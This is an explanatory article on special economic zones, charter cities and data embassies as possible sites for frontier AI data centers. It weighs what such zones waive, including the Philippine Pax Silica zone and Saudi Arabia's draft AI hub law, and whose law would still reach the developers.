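# Special economic zones and charter cities as sites for frontier compute

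## What are special economic zones, charter cities and frontier compute?

A special economic zone (SEZ) is a bounded area where a state's rules, usually on customs, tax or permits, differ from those in the rest of its territory. A charter city is a more ambitious project in which the host state, the country where the city is built, gives a new city its own commercial law, regulators or courts. Governments have used zones for more than sixty years to attract factories. Some now use them to attract data centers, including the very large ones where companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

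Those data centers interest regulators because a government that knows where the advanced chips are and who is using them has some control over what developers build. The worry is that a developer could escape that control by putting its chips in a zone. Lawyers call this regulatory arbitrage, which means shifting an activity, or its legal form, to a place with lighter rules. Whether it would work depends partly on which rules a zone can waive and partly on which laws apply to a data center for reasons other than its location.

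### Zones and free zones

*Special Economic Zones*, a 2019 chapter from the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, defines an SEZ in the most common way, as a clearly marked area with infrastructure support and a regulatory regime distinct from the rest of the economy. An ordinary industrial park has a marked area and perhaps roads and power lines, but it is not an SEZ because the same laws apply inside and outside it.

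A free zone is an SEZ built around exemption from customs duties, and often from taxes and limits on foreign ownership. It works as a separate customs territory, so a firm can bring goods in, process them and ship them out again without paying the host country's tariffs. Free zones are usually traced to Shannon, Ireland, where the authorities opened a customs-free industrial zone in 1959 beside an airport that was losing refueling business as longer-range jets stopped needing to land there.

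UNCTAD counted nearly 5,400 SEZs in 2019, up from about 500 in 1995. Other counts vary, mainly because they differ on what to include. fDi Intelligence, a publication on foreign investment, reports that the World Free Zones Organization counts more than 7,000, while the advisory firm Adrianople Group counts 4,921 after excluding zones with only one tenant. The lower count would therefore leave out a zone drawn around one company's AI data center.

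Many of these zones disappoint. UNCTAD found many that were underused for decades, and others that attracted investors but had few links to local suppliers. Governments keep opening them because they compete for the same mobile investment and because zones look cheap. Much of a zone's cost is uncollected tax, which policymakers rarely count. A large data center is an attractive tenant for a half-empty zone.

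### Charter cities

Paul Romer, an American economist who won the 2018 Nobel prize for work on growth, proposed the charter city. Romer (2010) argued in *Technologies, Rules, and Progress* that bad rules now hold poor countries back more than any shortage of resources or technology. Changing the rules for a whole nation is slow because leaders have to persuade or coerce everyone at once. A new city on nearly empty land avoids this problem because its rules apply only to people who choose to move there.

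Romer took Shenzhen as a model. China made it a special economic zone in 1980 and let foreign firms invest and hire there under market rules similar to those of neighboring Hong Kong. It grew from a thinly populated area into a city of roughly 15 million people. Its administrators remained accountable to the Chinese government, so the zone was still part of the state.

The fuller version of the proposal could involve several countries. Romer told the Center for Global Development, a research organization that works on poverty, that a charter city needs a host nation to supply the land, a source nation to supply the people, and a guarantor nation to assure everyone that the authorities will respect the charter. One country can fill all three roles, which makes the city much like an existing SEZ, only larger and with room for residents. Zones share a weakness, since the legislature that creates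 one can usually abolish it. The outside guarantor, the unusual part of the proposal, is meant to address this weakness.

The Charter Cities Institute, a nonprofit that promotes charter cities, uses the term only for developments of at least 1,000 hectares with a target population of at least 100,000 and an economy that does not depend on a single industry. A data center campus with a small technical staff would not meet this definition, whatever its legal status. However, the legal autonomy is what would attract an AI developer, and a data center could use it without needing most of the city.

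### How far a zone's autonomy can go

The lowest step is relief from customs duties and taxes, which nearly every zone offers to some degree. This can save a data center a lot of money because equipment makes up so much of its cost. A 5 percent duty on $20 billion of imported chips, for example, would be $1 billion. The relief does not change any rules on how the owner uses the chips.

At the next step, the zone speeds up permits. An investor might deal with one office for land, building permission, licenses and work permits, instead of a dozen ministries. National standards can stay the same.

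Some zones also have their own regulator, which writes and enforces rules for the firms inside. A few add their own commercial law and courts. The Dubai International Financial Centre, created in 2004, has a financial regulator, civil and commercial laws that draw on English common law, and courts that work in English. Charter cities belong at this more autonomous end of the scale. The Charter Cities Institute's *FAQ* (2021) distinguishes them from SEZs and free ports by their authority to reform all areas of administration and regulation, and the institute's *Model Charter Reference Guide* (2022) has articles on a judiciary, taxes and fees, and city borrowing. Próspera, a privately run zone in Honduras, is the best-known attempt to build something like a charter city.

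Even here, host states normally keep control over criminal law, defense and treaties. The United Arab Emirates, for example, exempts its financial free zones from federal civil and commercial law, but federal criminal law, including the law against money laundering, still applies in them. Hong Kong has more autonomy than almost any zone, including its own criminal law, but Beijing still controls its defense and foreign affairs.

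Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty binds a state across its entire territory unless the parties intend otherwise. If a host state joined an international agreement on AI, the agreement would therefore ordinarily apply in its zones, and a zone could not opt out by itself.

### Whose law reaches a zone

A state can apply its law to an activity only if it has some link to that activity. This link is called the basis of jurisdiction, and four kinds matter for data centers.

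| Basis | The link | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | The activity takes place on the state's soil | A company that builds a data center in Indiana needs an air quality permit there |
| Nationality | The person or company belongs to the state | US anti-bribery law covers an American company that bribes an official abroad |
| Market | The company sells into the state | The European Union's AI Act covers a developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer has its seat |
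| Controlled item | The activity uses goods or technology that the state controls | US export rules follow an advanced chip abroad, so reselling it to certain buyers requires a US license |

A zone changes only the first row, and only for the host. It is a bargain between the host state and the firms inside, so it removes host-state rules but does not by itself remove any other state's. Suppose an American company trains a model in a foreign zone, on chips under US export control, and then sells access to the model in Europe. Even if the host has waived its duties, its permits and most of its commercial law, US law can still apply to the company because it is American and to the chips because they are controlled goods, and EU law applies to the product. The zone does not provide what the developer would need to escape all of these laws: a new nationality, different chips and customers outside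 Europe.

Some of the four bases carry more authority than others. Nobody disputes territory or nationality, but the controlled item is more contentious. When the United States tried in 1982 to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology, the European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality in international law. The United States has continued to use the controlled item as a basis.

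A law that applies in a foreign zone can also be hard to enforce there. A state may forbid its companies to do something in the zone, but it cannot send inspectors or police there without the host's consent. It has to act through what it can reach from home, such as the parent company's assets, its executives or the next shipment of chips. So a zone whose host refuses to cooperate could still cause problems for other governments, even where their laws plainly apply.

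### Frontier compute

In AI, "compute" means computing power, and "frontier compute" means clusters of advanced AI chips large enough to train the most capable models of the day. The size required grows quickly. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

One of the largest sites in 2026 is a campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon owns the chips and the AI company Anthropic uses them. It ranks first in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, the electrical capacity its computing hardware needs. Cooling and other overheads add roughly a fifth to that at peak, based on the factor Epoch AI normally uses for companies like Amazon. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts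 on average.

Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) puts the site's capital cost at $39.3 billion and its computing power at 818,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. The site uses more chips than that because Amazon's Trainium2 chips are individually weaker. Nearly 500,000 were running in the first seven buildings in October 2025. At the same ratio of chips to computing power, the eighteen buildings now in operation would hold roughly 1.3 million.

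A site with less power can have more computing capacity. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, has less power than New Carlisle, at 824 megawatts, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) estimates that Abilene has 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter more than New Carlisle, because its chips do more computation per megawatt. Epoch AI estimates all these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and it expects its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80 percent of the time. A site of this size does not necessarily train one model at a time, since operators can split it among many jobs and users.

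### Why compute looks governable

Compute governance means using control over, or knowledge of, chips and data centers to regulate AI. Later work usually starts from the case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and the finished model are information, which people can copy easily. Chips are physical objects, and the paper argues that they are easier to govern because they are detectable, excludable, quantifiable and made by few suppliers.

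Frontier data centers are detectable because they are so large. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues gave the example of a planned Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100 chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts. New Carlisle is about forty times as large on both measures, which strengthens this part of the argument, and no zone could host such a site discreetly. But the paper also notes that an owner might put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding the building does not reveal which models are training in it. Developers may also learn to spread training across many smaller sites, which are the ones outsiders know least about. *Largest AI Data Center*, a 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, estimates that the group's data cover only 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, although the group looked for the biggest sites first and probably missed few of them.

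A chip is excludable because whoever holds it can stop others from using it, if necessary by cutting its power. Anyone who wants to use one must own it or rent it from someone who does. In a zone, this mostly favors the data center's operator and the host state, whose police can enter the building. A worried government elsewhere has its best chance to exclude users earlier, when the chips are being sold.

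People can quantify compute by counting chips and measuring their speed. A law can therefore apply only above a threshold, such as a given amount of computation used to train a model. This works as well in a zone as anywhere else, provided somebody has a duty to report the amount.

The fourth property gives other states most of their leverage over a zone. Sastry and colleagues described a supply chain concentrated in a few companies: TSMC in Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands made the lithography machines TSMC relied on, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data center graphics chips. Chip design has since become somewhat less concentrated. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) describes a tally of the world's AI chips that covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei,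 and New Carlisle runs on chips that Nvidia did not design.

Huawei matters most here because China is building a supply chain that other governments cannot cut off. For now, developers who use Huawei's chips need more electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei site at Horinger in China needs 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, about two and a half times as much power per unit of computing as Abilene. A zone that relied on such chips would be less exposed to US export controls but would need a much bigger power station.

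The whole case has a weakness, which is that the four properties belong to the hardware, while the danger, if there is any, comes from the model. Once training ends, the developer can take the model out of the zone as a file and run copies on far fewer chips. Sastry and colleagues rate a trained model low on detectability and conclude that regulators need to act during development, before copies exist. If that is right, the location of the training site matters a good deal.

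### Building faster and being watched less

A developer might move to a zone to build faster or to face less oversight, and it is easy to mistake one motive for the other.

There is good evidence that developers will pay more to build faster. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that at least three of the seven US sites in OpenAI's Stargate project will burn natural gas on site to avoid the long queue for a grid connection, which will probably save time but raise the cost. A company in that position wants land, power and quick permits. It may not object to reporting its training runs or admitting inspectors, and a host state could ask for both in return for fast-tracking the project.

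A company that wants less oversight is looking for exemptions from safety tests, accident reporting and liability for what its model does. Zones ordinarily offer customs, tax and permit relief, which includes none of these exemptions. Many countries have no AI law to waive, so a zone there offers such a company little that the rest of the country does not.

Zones can still weaken oversight even if no one intends it. UNCTAD found that even where national health and safety rules formally applied inside a zone, the authorities often enforced them less because they did not want to disturb the businesses there. They could be similarly lenient with a data center that funds half the zone. But UNCTAD also reports that lax social and environmental rules no longer attract investors as they once did, especially in industries where companies have reputations to protect, as the leading AI companies do.

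The two motives do overlap when it comes to permits. An environmental permit delays the builder, but the application is also a public record. Epoch AI took its estimate of New Carlisle's future power capacity from an air quality permit filed in May 2026. A zone that scrapped such permits only to save time would also remove one way for outsiders to learn how large a site will be. The host could avoid this by dropping the waiting period but still requiring builders to file.

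## Which zones are being offered to AI data centers, and what do they waive?

By late 2026 five Asian governments had offered AI companies zones or zone-like terms, and several American groups had proposed their own. These offers mostly waive taxes, customs duties and limits on foreign ownership, and speed up permits. China also relaxes some rules on sending data abroad. None of the offers exempts a developer from testing a model for dangerous abilities, reporting accidents or paying for harm the model causes, though most of the hosts impose few such duties anywhere in their territory.

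| Offer | What it waives or speeds up | What it asks in return | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| India: tax holiday for foreign cloud companies | Indian tax on their worldwide cloud income until 2047 | A listed data center run by an Indian company; an Indian reseller for local sales | Large projects, many of which companies announced before the tax holiday |
| Oman: special zone for AI | Customs duty, ownership limits, income tax for a period | A license from the zone authority | An announcement, but no frontier site |
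| United Arab Emirates: free zones with AI licenses | Ownership limits, customs duty, some corporate tax | A license and a presence in the zone | Working zones, mainly for small firms |
| China: free trade zones | Reviews and paperwork for sending some data abroad | Data must not be on the zone's restricted list | Lists in force since 2024 |
| United States: Freedom Cities | Some federal agencies' rules | Unsettled | A draft bill |
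| United States: OpenAI's AI economic zones | Slow permits | Unsettled | A proposal |
| United States: Special Compute Zones | Slow permits, access to federal land | Strong security against theft of models | A proposal |
| Philippines: Economic Security Zone | Two years' rent | Investors pay for buildings, power and water | Land, but no signed framework |

### Tax breaks in India and the Gulf

Foreign companies that sell cloud services worldwide from servers in India normally risk Indian tax on part of their profits, because the tax authorities can treat the servers as a local branch. India's Finance Bill 2026, which came with the February budget, removes that risk until 2047 for companies on a government list. They must use a data center that an Indian company owns and operates, and they must sell to customers in India through an Indian reseller, whose profits India can tax.

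If the Indian company that runs the data center belongs to the same group as the foreign company, the bill lets it declare a profit of 15 percent of its costs, which avoids a dispute with the tax office over the true figure. A subsidiary that spends $100 million a year running servers would declare a profit of $15 million and pay tax on that.

The tax holiday applies to a listed data center wherever it is located, so this is not strictly an SEZ, although a listed site could also be inside one. It does not waive India's data protection law or its labeling rules for AI-generated media. It may not have caused much of the construction, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon had all announced very large investments in India by the end of 2025.

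A host country's tax holiday also does not bind the investor's home government. On November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad, arguing that China could eventually take over the facilities. *Trump's data centre threat can throw a spanner in India's AI ambitions* (2026) suggests that the three American companies might have to choose between the Indian market and a penalty at home. The threat is not yet policy, but such a tax could easily cost a company more than the Indian holiday saves it.

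Oman has announced a special zone for AI. The country's general zone law offers the usual incentives of full foreign ownership, customs exemption and long income tax holidays, none of which concern what a tenant's models can do.

Some free zones in the United Arab Emirates let a start-up get its business license, registration, visas, office space and time on AI chips through one office. The Dubai International Financial Centre, for example, sells a discounted license to AI companies and runs a campus for them. These packages suit a small firm that wants to adapt an existing model, but they include far too little computing for frontier training.

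The tax relief is also worth less to a large multinational than to a start-up. Since January 2025, the Emirates and Oman have topped up the tax of large multinationals to 15 percent, including in their free zones, under an international agreement on minimum taxation. The threshold is €750 million in annual revenue, which any company able to pay for a site like New Carlisle would almost certainly exceed.

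Zone packages had little to do with the biggest sites in these regions. The AI campus in Abu Dhabi is based on a deal between governments, and Saudi Arabia's draft hub law covers which country's law would govern the data. In Malaysia, Johor's data center boom was well under way before Malaysia and Singapore agreed on a joint zone there in January 2025.

### Data rules in China's free trade zones

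China's zones come closest to waiving a digital regulation. Under national law, a company must pass a security assessment by the internet regulator before sending abroad large amounts of personal data or any data that the state classes as important. For smaller amounts of personal data, it can sign a standard contract or get a certificate instead. Since March 2024, each free trade zone has been able to list the data that still needs these steps, and companies in the zone can send everything else abroad without them. Tianjin published the first list in May 2024, and Beijing and Shanghai followed.

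A separate pilot lets foreign companies wholly own data centers in parts of Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen, which China otherwise restricts.

A foreign carmaker can use the lists to send driving records to its engineers at home. An AI developer might use them to get training data out of China, but it would then train its model elsewhere. The zones therefore loosen control over data but do little about compute. China's generative AI rules, which require many services offered to the public to register and pass a security assessment, still apply in the zones. Provincial authorities must also approve each list before it takes effect, so a zone cannot decide alone that sensitive data may leave.

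### The American proposals

As a candidate in March 2023, Trump proposed a contest to charter up to ten new "Freedom Cities" on empty federal land. After he returned to office, a lobbying group with ties to Próspera, the Honduran zone, worked on a draft bill that would let such cities seek relief from federal agencies, including those that approve drugs, license nuclear reactors and protect the environment. Supporters suggested sites including the Presidio, a park in San Francisco, and the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay. By January 2026 reports described the effort as dormant, and no Freedom City exists.

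A data center would probably gain more from faster reactor licensing than from any of the other relief, because a lack of power so often delays these projects. The bill could not have waived much federal AI safety law, since the United States had very little.

OpenAI proposed a narrower kind of zone in policy papers in late 2024 and early 2025. In these AI economic zones, local, state and federal governments would work together to speed up permits for data centers and the power plants that supply them. In March 2025 the company separately asked the federal government to relieve AI developers of state AI laws nationwide. A nationwide request makes sense for a developer, since some laws apply to the company or its product regardless of where its data centers are.

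The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, designed its Special Compute Zones as a trade. The government would provide federal land and speed up environmental review for clusters of at least five gigawatts, nearly five times the IT power of New Carlisle. In return, developers would protect their models against theft, including by foreign intelligence services. The trade is plausible because it would save developers time, which is what they are shortest of. But protecting a model from theft doesn't show whether it is safe for its owner to use.

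In January 2025 President Biden ordered U.S. agencies to offer federal land for gigawatt-scale data centers to developers that met security standards. The order also called for assessments of the national security implications of models trained there. President Trump revoked it in July 2025 but continued the effort to build data centers on federal land, and the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. A government can therefore impose AI duties at favored sites as well as waive them, but a later president may revoke duties that rest on a presidential order.

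### The Philippine zone

The Philippine project has attracted more attention than any of these, largely because of reports that it would be an AI hub on Philippine soil under American law. It is part of Pax Silica, an initiative the United States launched in December 2025 to build AI supply chains among friendly countries, from minerals and energy to chips, and to depend less on China. The initiative had 23 members by July 2026 (Seth 2026, *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub*). The Lowy Institute's *The Philippines has a golden chance to get Pax Silica right*, which broadly favors joining, notes that the initiative's two-page declaration is non-binding and has no means of enforcement.

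On April 16, 2026, the US State Department announced that the Philippines had joined and was offering 4,000 acres (about 1,620 hectares) for an "Economic Security Zone". The land is in New Clark City, north of Manila, and belongs to the Bases Conversion and Development Authority (BCDA), a state agency that redevelops former military bases. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines, US to build 1,619-hectare 'economic security zone' in Luzon* (2026) quotes the State Department's plans for joint governance, "internationally enforceable contracts" and "expert dispute resolution". The US hoped the zone would be the first of a network across several continents.

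#### Whose law would apply

Press reports soon went further than the announcement. Beltran's *Can a US-governed 'Pax Silica' hub turn Philippines into a chip powerhouse?* described a zone that would reportedly operate under US common law. Other reports said American staff at the site would receive diplomatic immunity.

The reports described terms that Washington had requested and Manila had refused. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, visited the site on May 18 and indicated that the two sides might still negotiate treating the hub as diplomatic property, like an embassy. Joshua Bingcang, the head of the BCDA, said the Americans had already requested this and his government had rejected it outright. Manila Bulletin's *US wants American law to govern new Philippine AI hub* (2026) reports that he called the project "a regular business development contract" and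 said that anything beyond the Investors' Lease Act and the BCDA's own charter would be illegal. The Next Web's *The US is building a 4,000-acre AI hub in the Philippines* quotes him on immunity for staff: "That's their request but we did not agree to that."

By August the United States appeared to have conceded. Pacific Forum's *The Pilot 50* (2026), which compares the two governments' frameworks, lists the US proposal as "agreed to operate without extraterritoriality and diplomatic immunity". No signed text confirms this, so the issue could in principle be reopened.

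Helberg's reason for the request was that investors need protections that outlast administrations in both countries. The Philippine president serves a single six-year term, and a successor may not support the arrangement. Romer wanted charter cities to have an outside guarantor for a similar reason, but here the guarantor would also have been most investors' home government. An American developer would have escaped some Philippine law but no American law, so the request is a poor example of a company fleeing oversight at home.

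#### What the lease offers

The terms officials have made public are fairly ordinary. Investors get two years without lease payments while they plan the site, and the BCDA counts the lost rent as its contribution. The agency will determine the rent from the third year separately. A 2025 amendment to Philippine law lets foreign investors lease land for up to 99 years, but it applies across the country. The Next Web judges the package generous but not exceptional for Southeast Asia.

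A single "master lessee" would develop the site and bring in other firms. According to Manila Bulletin's *Philippine-US economic security zone eyes groundbreaking before Marcos steps down* (2026), the BCDA would keep final approval over who invests. As landlord, the BCDA could use this veto for oversight, by refusing a data center or admitting one only on conditions.

At a Senate hearing on August 14, Bingcang said that the Philippine government would provide only the land and that private investors would provide everything else, including power and water. Newsbytes.PH's *Pax Silica plans still unclear as BCDA admits lack of local consultation* (2026) also reports that investors had not yet submitted a development plan.

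#### Factories or data centers

The zone is mainly for factories, although the State Department calls it "AI-native" and The Next Web lists AI computing among its intended uses, along with chip packaging and mineral processing. The more than 20 American companies that had shown interest by May were in fields such as robotics, electronics, renewable energy and water management.

In August, Bingcang said that any data centers would mainly serve chip companies on the site and would not be large facilities for customers around the world, according to Newsbytes.PH's *BCDA* (2026). On November 20, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said that the development would include no data centers at all, as Sarabia (2026) reports in *Marcos defends Pax Silica amid protests, clarifies no deal signed with US*. The statements differ, and both men were responding to critics of the project's power and water use,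 but neither statement allows for a frontier training site.

The economics also favor chip packaging over AI training in the Philippines. PwC's analysis *Pax Silica* notes that the country's electricity prices have long been among the highest in the region. A packaging plant also needs power, but it can benefit from the country's experienced electronics workforce, while a training cluster employs few people and spends heavily on electricity.

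#### The protests and the state of the project

Opponents fear that the project will displace farmers and the indigenous Aeta people, take scarce water and tie the country to American military interests. *Pax Silica and the Cost of "Progress"* (2026), a brief by the environmental group CEC Philippines, argues that regulators should assess the whole chain from mines to waste disposal, because compliance inside the zone does not rule out damage elsewhere. Sovereignty is especially sensitive at Clark, which was a US military base until the early 1990s.

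The government says no farmers will lose their homes, because planners designated the land as buildable in 2019. But the BCDA admitted at the August hearing that it had not finished consulting the affected communities. GMA News reports that the agency is considering solar farms for power and tanks to collect rainwater.

The protests peaked in November, when Manila hosted the Association of Southeast Asian Nations summit and Trump visited. Human Rights Watch estimated that about 6,000 people took part in Manila and that police detained at least 245 (cited in Docot 2026, *Marcos: Pax Silica signing not part of Trump's visit agenda*). A broadcaster reported on November 19 that 236 of those arrested had been released while investigations continued.

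The two governments had planned to sign a framework agreement that month. In early November, Manila was still waiting for an American response to the proposed text, according to *Philippines Awaits US Response on Pax Silica Deal for High-Tech Industrial Hub* (Ayeng, 2026). The visit passed without a signing. Marcos then said his government had yet to negotiate specific terms, which is hard to reconcile with the rent-free period and preliminary agreement that officials described in April, unless he was referring only to the framework.

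Smith (2026) reports in *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal* that trade officials still hoped to conclude the agreement by the end of the year. Opponents have asked the government to publish the draft, and Smith argues that people cannot comment properly on an agreement they cannot read. They also need the text to judge what the zone would waive. Officials have aimed to break ground in 2028, but even that looks optimistic without a development plan, and Marcos leaves office in the middle of that year.

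### The case against zones for data centers

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, opposes special treatment for data centers in general. Residents can often find out about a project and object to it only during permitting and environmental review, so a zone that speeds these up may also shut residents out. Data centers also raise local electricity bills, use local water and cause pollution from gas turbines. Tax breaks reduce what the public gets in return, and a finished data center employs few people for its size. AI Now also objects that public money and land strengthen companies that already have too much power.

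Advocates of the American zones reply that slow permitting does not reliably protect anyone. Developers in a hurry already use on-site gas power, as at Stargate, and faster approval of transmission lines and reactors might give them a cleaner option. Advocates also argue that if the United States makes building too hard, the largest clusters will go to the Gulf, where the US government would have less control over their security.

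The two sides disagree partly about how much of the delay comes from reviews that catch real problems, which surely varies by site. AI Now has the stronger case on jobs and tax, because zones are usually justified by the employment and suppliers they bring, and a data center brings less of both than a factory does. The Philippine government seems to agree, since it has defended its zone by promising jobs and denying that it will host data centers.

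The advocates' security argument has merit, but it supports only some of the offers. Special Compute Zones would require a real commitment from developers in exchange for faster permits. India requires a local reseller, the Gulf free zones charge a license fee, and OpenAI's proposal did not specify a safety condition. A government that gives up its tax revenue and permit process on those terms has less to bargain with if it later wants to inspect what its tenants are training.

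## Can a data center in one country run under another country's law?

It can in part. A data embassy is a data center, or part of one, that operates in a host state under another country's law. An ordinary zone waives some of the host's rules, whereas a data embassy is supposed to replace them with a second country's rules. Estonia's site in Luxembourg, the best-known example, keeps Luxembourg's officials out but does not replace Luxembourg's law. Bahrain replaces its own law, but only for foreign customers' data. Saudi Arabia has drafted a much broader scheme but does not appear to have adopted it.

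### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

In 2007 cyberattacks took some Estonian government and bank websites offline. Fawcett, Jhala and Osman, in *Diplomatic immunity for data*, trace Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg to the government's response, which included keeping a copy of essential records abroad. The embassy is a room of servers in a data center that Luxembourg's government owns. The ten databases chosen for it include the treasury's information system and the registers of pensions, businesses and identity documents, according to GovInsider's *Estonia sets up “data embassy” in Luxembourg*.

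Estonia and Luxembourg signed a treaty on the site in June 2017. Luxembourg leases the room to Estonia and must protect the room as well as it protects its own facilities. No Luxembourg official, including a judge or police officer, may enter without Estonia's approval, and nobody may search the room. Estonia's equipment is immune from every form of legal process. Estonia's data have the status of state archives, which Luxembourg may not search or seize.

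Under this protection, called inviolability, a Luxembourg prosecutor who believed that one of the servers held evidence of a crime could not send police to collect it and would have to ask Estonia. Firefighters could go in without asking, because the treaty presumes approval in a fire or another emergency that needs immediate protective measures. The drafters plainly had physical dangers in mind, though a government alarmed by a training run might try to rely on the same clause.

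Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg contains no clause that makes the server room Estonian territory or applies Estonian law inside it, although Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, told Euronews (2019) that under the agreement "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". *Projet de loi portant approbation* (Chambre des Députés, 2017), the bill in which Luxembourg's government explained the terms to its parliament, states that the site is not legally an embassy and that no person receives immunity. A technician who committed a crime in the room could therefore face prosecution in Luxembourg. Estonia controls the servers because it owns them and employs or hires the people who run them.

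Yeong, in *Understanding Data Embassies and Corridors*, objects to the embassy analogy because even a real embassy is on the host country's soil. The host's law applies there, but the host agrees not to enforce it by entering or searching. Mando Rachovitsa, a legal scholar at the University of Nottingham, is more impressed by the Estonian site and argues that a state can exercise digital sovereignty outside its territory by combining tailored international law with the right technology, in a paper that Legal Theory Blog summarizes in *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026). Both can be right, since Estonia controls its data in practice while local law still applies.

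Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg would be a poor basis for an AI data center. It lets Estonia use the room only to host its own data and systems, and the two governments have to agree on the equipment. Filling the room with AI chips and renting them to a developer would almost certainly breach those terms. Luxembourg can also end the treaty with 24 months' notice. Monaco opened a similar site in Luxembourg in 2021, also for government data.

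### Bahrain's law for foreign cloud customers

Bahrain's *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission, official translation, 2018) places the content of foreign cloud customers, including companies, under the exclusive jurisdiction of the customer's own state, an arrangement Estonia did not get. This content includes software, data and any "computational results" the customer obtains from the service, which would presumably cover a model trained on rented chips.

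In January 2026, Bahrain's finance minister used a German company as an example, saying that others could access its data in Bahrain only through a German court order (Arab News, *Bahrain still the only country with a ‘Data Embassy’ law*, 2026). Under the decree, a German court or authority could address its order to the company or to the cloud provider in Bahrain. The provider would have to send a copy to Bahrain's Attorney General. Once the order was final, Bahraini authorities would have to enforce it if Germany asked.

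All of this applies only to countries and data centers that Bahrain's cabinet has designated. According to Fawcett and colleagues, it had designated none by early 2020, more than a year after the decree. Bahrain has since extended the arrangement to Cyprus through a memorandum, described in *Bahrain and Cyprus sign data sovereignty initiative* by the iGA, Bahrain's digital government agency. Bahrain added Bermuda in February 2026, and Bernews' *Data Protection & Visa Agreements With Bahrain* (2026) reports that Bermuda received a certificate covering its companies' data. The cabinet can also remove a country, but the protection then lasts another 120 days.

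Bahrain's decree covers the customer's content but not the building, chips or power supply, so Bahrain can still regulate those. Legal protection also doesn't stop physical attacks. Drones struck Amazon data centers in the region in March 2026, and Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* credits the Gulf war with making the idea mainstream. The article warns that poorer countries may take on new dependencies under the label of sovereignty.

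### Saudi Arabia's three hubs

Saudi Arabia's communications regulator, CST, published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025. A hub is a data center in Saudi Arabia or a physically separate part of one. In its consultation notice, CST (2025) aimed one of the three types of hub at foreign governments and the other two at major AI and cloud companies.

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
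|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | A foreign government, called the guest country | An approved operator, for itself or its customers | Foreign customers of an approved Saudi provider |
| Whose law applies | The guest country's | The guest country's | For customers' content, the law of the state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated |
| Bilateral agreement | Required | Required, along with an agreement between the operator and the Saudi authority | Not required, but Saudi Arabia must approve the foreign state |
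| What Saudi Arabia can still do | End the agreement to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations end | The same | Withdraw approval to protect national security or sovereignty; act against harmful hosting or processing |

The private hub resembles Estonia's site but goes further, because the guest country's law would apply inside it. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* notes that the hub's staff could also receive immunities, which the Luxembourg treaty does not provide. The bilateral agreement would determine the extent of these immunities.

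An extended hub would bring a private company under the same kind of agreement. The guest country would have to guarantee that the company follows the relevant laws and good practice in data protection and cybersecurity. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds the draft unclear on whether extended hubs would share the private hub's privileges. If they did not, Saudi police might be able to enter a building where another country's law applied.

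The virtual hub is closer to Bahrain's system. A company incorporated in Saudi Arabia would run the data center and designate a foreign law for each customer's content. According to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), the foreign state needs Saudi approval but need not sign anything. In Al Tamimi's summary (2025), that state's authorities "shall exercise appropriate oversight, investigation and enforcement powers", though a Saudi law can only permit a foreign regulator to do this, not require it.

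Saudi Arabia would keep a broad power over virtual hubs. Pinsent Masons quotes a clause that would let Saudi authorities act when they reasonably consider that hosting or processing content could harm the Kingdom "or any other state". This could cover a model built to attack a neighbor's computer systems, but probably not a developer that merely skipped its safety tests.

There is no sign that Saudi Arabia had adopted the law by December 2026. An undated legal guide, CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, describes it as a draft that is not in force. In January 2026, Bahrain's minister still called his country's law the only one of its kind. In July, DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) listed many new Saudi AI policies and consultations, but not the hub law. The law would take effect sixty days after its official publication, according to the American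 law firm Reed Smith.

The CMS guide also notes that the draft does not regulate AI systems and that Saudi Arabia has no law specifically on AI. A hub would therefore exempt a developer mainly from Saudi rules on data protection and cybersecurity.

### Who could demand the training logs

Suppose the draft were in force, a Canadian company trained a model in a hub, and a regulator wanted the training logs. These logs record what ran on the chips, when and for how long.

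Canada could order the company to hand over the logs whichever hub it used, provided Canadian law gave some authority that power. The company is Canadian, and its staff could copy the logs to Canada over a network. The choice of hub affects which other governments could demand the logs and whether anyone besides the company would have to comply.

In a private hub, the company could train only on behalf of the Canadian government, since the hub would be for the guest country's sole use. Canada could get the logs from its own agency or from the company. If the bilateral agreement included the usual immunities, a Saudi regulator could not compel the agency or the company to disclose anything stored in the hub. An American regulator would probably have to ask the Canadian government.

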